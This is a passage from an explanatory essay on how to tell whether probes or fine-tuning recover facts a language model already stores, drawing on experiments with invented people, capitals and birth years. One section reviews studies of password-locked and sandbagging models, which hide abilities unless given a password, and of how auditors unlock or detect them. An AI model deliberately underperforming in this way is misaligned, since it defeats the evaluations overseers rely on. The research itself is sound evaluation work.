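| Everything | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 99.7 | 94.1 | 78.2 |
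| Attention layers | 94.6 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Everything, on known facts only | 99.9 | – | 95.8 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer the questions but learned almost none of the new facts, although it saw their answers throughout training. Kaplan and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid damaging old knowledge. It could also serve, like an update of only a few parameters, as an elicitation procedure that can hardly teach facts. But ordinary prompts already elicited the known facts in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether training the attention layers would also elicit facts that prompts miss.

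Another of their experiments gives a reason to train fresh copies of the target model on the invented people. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It rarely made such mistakes when the new places had random codes for names, even with a million of them. The researcher's invented people have Italian-sounding names, so training the target model on them first could damage what it stores about the real people.

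### Models with something to find

If a procedure does no better on the target model than on a model that never saw the facts, the target model may lack the facts, or the procedure may be unable to elicit them. Testing the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the knowledge in hidden form, helps to tell which.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to do their best work when the prompt contains a certain sentence, the password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's performance with the password shows that it has the ability, which the experimenters then try to elicit without the password.

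For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

The study has no model of the same size that lacks the ability, so it can't directly rule out that the demonstrations taught it. But one program is unlikely to teach a model to write code in general, and the test problems were separate from the training problems. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in others. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up performing better than Llama 7B, and they could hardly have learned to do that by copying it.

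The weak models that the locked models imitate provide some further evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained these weak models on the strong model's answers, and they remained much worse than the strong model. But they were also smaller, often with 1 billion parameters rather than 7 billion, so they may just have been poor learners.

In another check, the experimenters fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Performance still improved on two of the four tasks, though much less than it did with good demonstrations. This suggests that almost any training can begin to unlock a locked model.

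Positive controls can also show when a procedure misses an ability the model has. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution. A researcher who didn't know about the password might have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

Locking a model by fine-tuning may make the test too easy. In a small experiment with simple functions, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models that were locked from the start, and unlocking these took two to four times as much data. A procedure that works on an ordinary password-locked model may therefore still miss knowledge that a model's original training left hard to reach.

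Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used circuit breaking to build a more resistant kind of locked model. Prompts could still bring out its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could bring out its ability to write code. This makes the model a better test of what prompts can elicit. The abstract mentions no control for teaching, such as fine-tuning a model without the hidden ability in the same way, so the comparison between prompts and fine-tuning needs some caution.

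*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models with nothing deliberately hidden. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some of which did worse on certain tests unless they saw a password. Another team had to work out which ones. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every password-locked model, but it sometimes improved the others too. Even with this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

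One demonstration may not have taught the unlocked models anything new. They were versions of the same capable model and may have been performing below their best before it. They work as controls for deliberate hiding, but they aren't never-exposed models, because nobody had kept the relevant knowledge out of their training. Likewise, a model that nobody has trained to hide the birthplaces may still store them.

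Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years comes closest to a full set of controls for facts. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the years, until the model gave 98% of them correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some of the years while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld years fell to 35%, though the information was still there because the layers that had learned it hadn't changed.

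Retraining on some of these years quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%, about the same as for years the model had never learned to withhold. A model that had never seen any of the birth years reached at most 31.2% in the control experiment. The two figures come from separate experiments, but differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Facts learned in a fine-tune may be easier to recover than facts learned from web text.

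## When does a successful probe or fine-tune count as recovering knowledge?

The researcher's probe got 62% of the held-out birthplaces right on the target model and 36% on the never-exposed one. She wants to say that the target model knew where Marco Rossi was born and that her probe found it. Whether she is right depends partly on what "knew" means, which she can't settle with a control. Belinkov complains that studies of probes often use words such as "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

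One possible definition is that a procedure has found a fact if it produces the answer with little training. Another requires that the procedure would not have produced the answer if the model had never been exposed to the fact. A third requires that the model's own behaviour depends on the information.

### Ease of extraction

The argument for considering ease of extraction is that the presence of information alone doesn't show that a model stores a fact, since even an untrained network's activations contain everything that a name determines. If a model does store birthplaces, a little training is enough to extract them. If a procedure needs a lot of training or a very complex probe, it may have "learned the task" itself, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) puts it. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues is one way to measure this.

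Ease also seems to reflect something about the model, not only the probe. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took 70 relations, such as the continent a place is in, and gave every answer an arbitrary new label, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models on sentences about an invented novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences didn't mention continents. Then they asked the models for the emblems of places left out of the fine-tuning data. To get Munich right, a model has to connect it with the other European places, a connection it must have learned before fine-tuning.

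Before the fine-tune, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers (here, the continents) and how often the model ranked the right answer first. Within each model, the probe's score correlated with later success on held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations. The model's own accuracy correlated at 0.63 to 0.74, and at only 0.40 to 0.58 after they controlled for the probe's score. So later training can usually build on the facts that a linear probe reads easily. These are correlations between whole relations, though, and some unmeasured property could make a relation both easy to read and easy to build on.

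Mehri and Schütze call a fact inert if a model can recall it but can't build on it. Inert facts tend to be hard to read with a linear probe, so a researcher who relied only on a linear probe might conclude that the model lacks such a fact when she could have got it by asking the model.

The main objection to ease of elicitation as a test is that a fact can be hard to elicit for reasons unrelated to how well the model learned it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small Pythia model on the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 capitals only as statements, while the other read them as statements and in four more forms, such as questions and commands. Both copies then read the same 1,000 new capitals, only as statements. The table gives the percentage of these new capitals that each copy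 produced afterwards. Only the first form of request in the table had appeared in training.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The two copies had identical training on the new capitals and did equally well on the statement form, so the large differences in the middle rows must come from the first stage. The score on the list form ("- Capital of X:") stayed at 0.0% even with four times as much training on the new capitals. The facts were still in the model, because the score rose to 96.3% when Jang and colleagues took the activations just before the answer from a statement request and put them into the list request.

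They did nearly as well, reaching 92.1%, by adding a single fixed direction to those activations. They computed that direction from prompts about the "value" of a country, ending in "is" or in a colon, so it can't have contained any capitals. Even first-stage training on wrong capitals raised the average for the two colon forms from 1.2% to 68.1%. Like random labels in a prompt, this training helped the model give answers that the training itself did not supply.

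Someone who defends ease as the criterion can fairly reply that the right request would have extracted the capitals easily all along. The criterion then depends on the easiest procedure anyone has tried, so failing to extract a fact never proves that the model lacks it. The size of the effect also varies between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list form without the extra practice, and Jang and colleagues warn that facts learned from natural text may behave differently.

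### Counterfactual dependence

The counterfactual criterion is closest to the ordinary difference between finding and teaching, because it compares the model with one that was never exposed to the fact but still has every other possible source of the answer. Ease of learning doesn't rule out those other sources, since a surname pattern can also be very easy to learn.

A stored fact can cause a model's answer even when the answer doesn't depend on it, because the model has another way to reach that answer. For example, a model may store Marco's birthplace and also be able to guess it from his surname. Even if it used the stored fact, it would have given the same answer without it.

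The comparison model also has to lack the fact and nothing else, because other gaps in its training can make it fail. In the experiment with invented capitals, answers to the list request depended both on reading the new capitals and on earlier practice with other requests, so a model without the practice fails just as a model without the facts would. When researchers train on the fact itself, they have to compare learning speeds instead, as in the savings method.

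### Use

A probe's score doesn't show whether the target model uses the information the probe reads. A tree's rings record past droughts, but we wouldn't say the tree knows about them. Under the use criterion, information that never affects a model's behaviour isn't the model's knowledge either.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks easily pick up information their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, they kept only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with any decision. For one type of network, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with,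 since both scores fell to about 63% when those vectors were random.

In another experiment, a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, which was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. This is less surprising given how much of their input untrained networks preserve. Both experiments also used small networks trained on one narrow task, while a language model has to predict many kinds of text, and almost any fact could help it predict some of them.

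To test directly whether BERT uses the properties a probe can find, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical and other properties from its final activations and measured how well it still identified words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did clearly better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions. BERT got about 94% of words right before any deletion.

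| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Words right afterwards | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

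BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. It did slightly better without the information about phrases, although probes could read that information well. The evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' claim that BERT also used grammatical relations. Its activations have only 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions ruined its performance almost as thoroughly as removing the information about those relations.

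The conclusion also depends on whether BERT can see the word. The table covers words it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. They caution that their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property removed from an earlier one.

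Other studies have also found that models do not always use what probes can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read three properties from networks trained on sequences of brackets, but that the networks used only one of them, the most recent bracket still open. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features most aligned with a probe for separating true statements from false ones need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which swapping certain activations changed the count even though probes could read little about the count from those activations. Ease of decoding and use do sometimes go together, as in work by Lovering and colleagues, cited by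 Belinkov, in which models relied more on properties with a shorter codelength.

The best reply to the use criterion is that information a model doesn't use may still be recoverable knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues argue only against treating probes as evidence of how a model does its task, and they accept that probes can show what information is available for later use. For example, Deeb and Roger's model had learned to withhold invented birth years. Its answers hardly depended on those years, but a little retraining made the model give them again.

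A strict use criterion would treat a model that hides a fact like one that lacks it. A looser version could require only that the model use the fact under some prompt or after some training, but that version is hard to distinguish from a criterion based on ease of extraction.

### Five hard cases

A fact counts as recovered knowledge under all the criteria when it is stored in the model, can't be guessed, comes out after two examples about other people, and affects what the model writes. The cases in this table meet some of the criteria but not others.

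| Case | Easy to extract? | Dependent on exposure? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a fact strengthens a weak association | More easily than an unknown fact | Only the speed of learning | Slightly |
| A conclusion follows from stored facts, but the model never drew it | If combining them takes little training | On the stored facts, not on the conclusion | No |
| One example selects between two stored answers | Yes | The two candidates, but not always the choice | Yes, both |
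| The probe computes the fact from other facts | Yes | Only the other facts | Not necessarily |
| The fact is both stored and guessable | Yes | No | Possibly, but tests can miss it |

For the weak association, suppose the target model assigns a 15% probability to Siena as Marco's birthplace, and a never-exposed model assigns 10%. The researcher then fine-tunes the target on this fact until the probability reaches 80%. The increase from 10% to 80% is three bits. The target had about 0.6 of them before fine-tuning, which supplied the other 2.4. By this measure, the procedure found about a fifth of the fact and taught the rest, even though the same head start could produce savings of 75%.

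Models may often have weak knowledge of a fact before fine-tuning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that where a model already weakly links a medical term to its code, fine-tuning may adjust existing probabilities rather than create the link, but they didn't look inside the model to check. Kaplan and colleagues dropped every fact between HighlyKnown and Unknown, so their results provide no evidence about weakly known facts.

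A target model may also have the facts needed for a conclusion it has never drawn. Suppose its training data says that Marco Rossi was born in the same hospital as his cousin Anna and that Anna was born in Siena, but never gives Marco's birthplace. After fine-tuning on facts about other people, the model answers "Siena" when asked where Marco was born. This answer doesn't count as found if the comparison model was trained without only the sentence "Marco Rossi was born in Siena", because the target never saw that sentence either and the two models are the same. The answer does count if the comparison model was trained without the sentences about the hospital. If a second language model decodes both facts from the target's activations and combines them, the target supplied the facts but not the reasoning.

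The text often supports a conclusion without strictly implying it. Mehri and Schütze give the example of a woman who grew up in France and writes in French. No text mentions her native language, so a model that answers "French" has inferred it.

One training example can make a model choose between two stored answers by teaching it which answer is right or by showing it which question is meant. Suppose half of the texts about Marco Rossi say he is from Siena and half say Pisa, and the model gives each city 50%. The model has narrowed ten cities to two, and the training example "Marco Rossi, Siena" teaches it which of the two is right. Now suppose there are two Marco Rossis, a footballer from Siena and a painter from Pisa, and the training example is about another footballer. This example only shows which Marco the researcher means, and the model already knew where he was from.

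Ease and use do not distinguish these situations, but the researcher can tell them apart by changing the example instead of the model. An example with the wrong city would make the model give a false answer about the same man, while one about another painter would make it give a true answer about the other Marco.

A probe may succeed by computing the answer itself from other information in the model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from Llama 2's activations for their names. With the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation (an R² of 0.911). But as they point out, the activations might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the training data.

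To test whether the model has coordinates of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured a place's error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, for which chance is 50%. Leaving out the place's country raised the average error from 7% to 16%. They call this weak evidence for such coordinates, because features for other kinds of region could produce the same result.

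*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reanalysed the data using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and a probe on the model's activations had an R² of 0.88. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country, without a language model, gives an R² of about 0.96. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country, the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe on what remained could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of about 0.5, so the activations contained some finer information. But differences within countries make up only 3% or 4% of the variation in coordinates.

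If the probe puts Siena at the latitude of central Italy, the model may have supplied only the fact that Siena is in Italy, and the probe may have supplied the latitude. The model's training text must have included something that places Siena in Italy, but it needn't have included the latitude, and the model needn't ever have used the latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark have better evidence that a model uses information about dates. When they fixed the activation of a single unit in Llama 2, the model changed the decade in which it placed a song, a film and a book.

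When a model has stored a fact that it could also guess, the guess acts as a backup, which is why the target model's lead of 52 people fell short of the estimated 81 stored birthplaces. Deleting a stored birthplace from the activations might not change the answer either, because the model could still guess Siena from the surname. Stored facts and guesses can be told apart only where they give different answers, as when Li and colleagues gave invented people details that didn't suit their names.

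### From a good score to "the model knew"

It is tempting to argue that a procedure succeeded on held-out facts, the baselines failed, and so the model knew. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The procedure gave correct answers about facts that were not in its training data.
2. The baselines did not give those answers.
3. If neither the training data nor a baseline can supply an answer, it came entirely from the target model.
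4. The target model supplied the fact itself, not other facts from which it follows.
5. A model that holds a fact in this way knows it.

An experiment can support the first two premises, but the others are assumptions. In the weak-association case, premise 1 fails if the fine-tuning data included Marco's birthplace. If training on other people was enough to raise the probability of Siena from 15% to 80%, premise 5 is doubtful, because a probability of 15% is hardly knowledge. Under the use criterion, premise 5 fails for information that the model never acts on.

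Premise 4 fails for the conclusion that the model never drew. Premise 3 fails for the example that selects an answer and for the computed latitude, because the training data and the model each contributed something. Premise 2 fails when a fact is both stored and guessable. The baseline gets such a fact right, so the argument doesn't apply, although the model may well have known the fact.

The relabelled continents are an especially clear counterexample to premise 3. Munich wasn't in the fine-tuning data, and a baseline with no geographic information would do badly, yet a fine-tuned model can answer "crab". The model already knew something about Munich, but it must have learned the label during fine-tuning because Mehri and Schütze had drawn the labels at random.

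### Two hundred people and one person

Even if all five premises hold for most of the 200 people, they don't settle whether the target model knew Marco's birthplace. The never-exposed model "failed" only relative to the target model, with 36% right compared with 62%. On the earlier estimate, 81 of the probe's 124 correct answers came from birthplaces stored in the target model, and the other 43 were correct guesses. If Marco's birthplace is among the 124 and we know nothing else about him, the chance that the model stored it is about 65%.

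It may help that the never-exposed model got Marco wrong. If the two models always guess alike, the target's correct answer can't have been a guess. But if their guesses are unrelated, the never-exposed model's mistake leaves the chance at 65%. The models are probably somewhere in between, and she would have to measure how often they guess alike on people neither has read about.

A probe can have a high overall score and still predict individual items poorly. On the places for which Barenholtz could compare it with other methods, the Llama 2 probe had an R² of about 0.9, but half of its predictions were off by more than 750 kilometres.

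To find out about Marco alone, the researcher would have to vary only the fact about him, for example by training several copies of the model on text that says he was born in Siena and several on text that says Pisa. She would keep everything else the same and check whether the probe's answer matches the text. For a real person and a large model, this would be too expensive to justify for one birthplace. She can usually report only an estimated share, such as 41% of the 200 people, and can't identify which people it includes.
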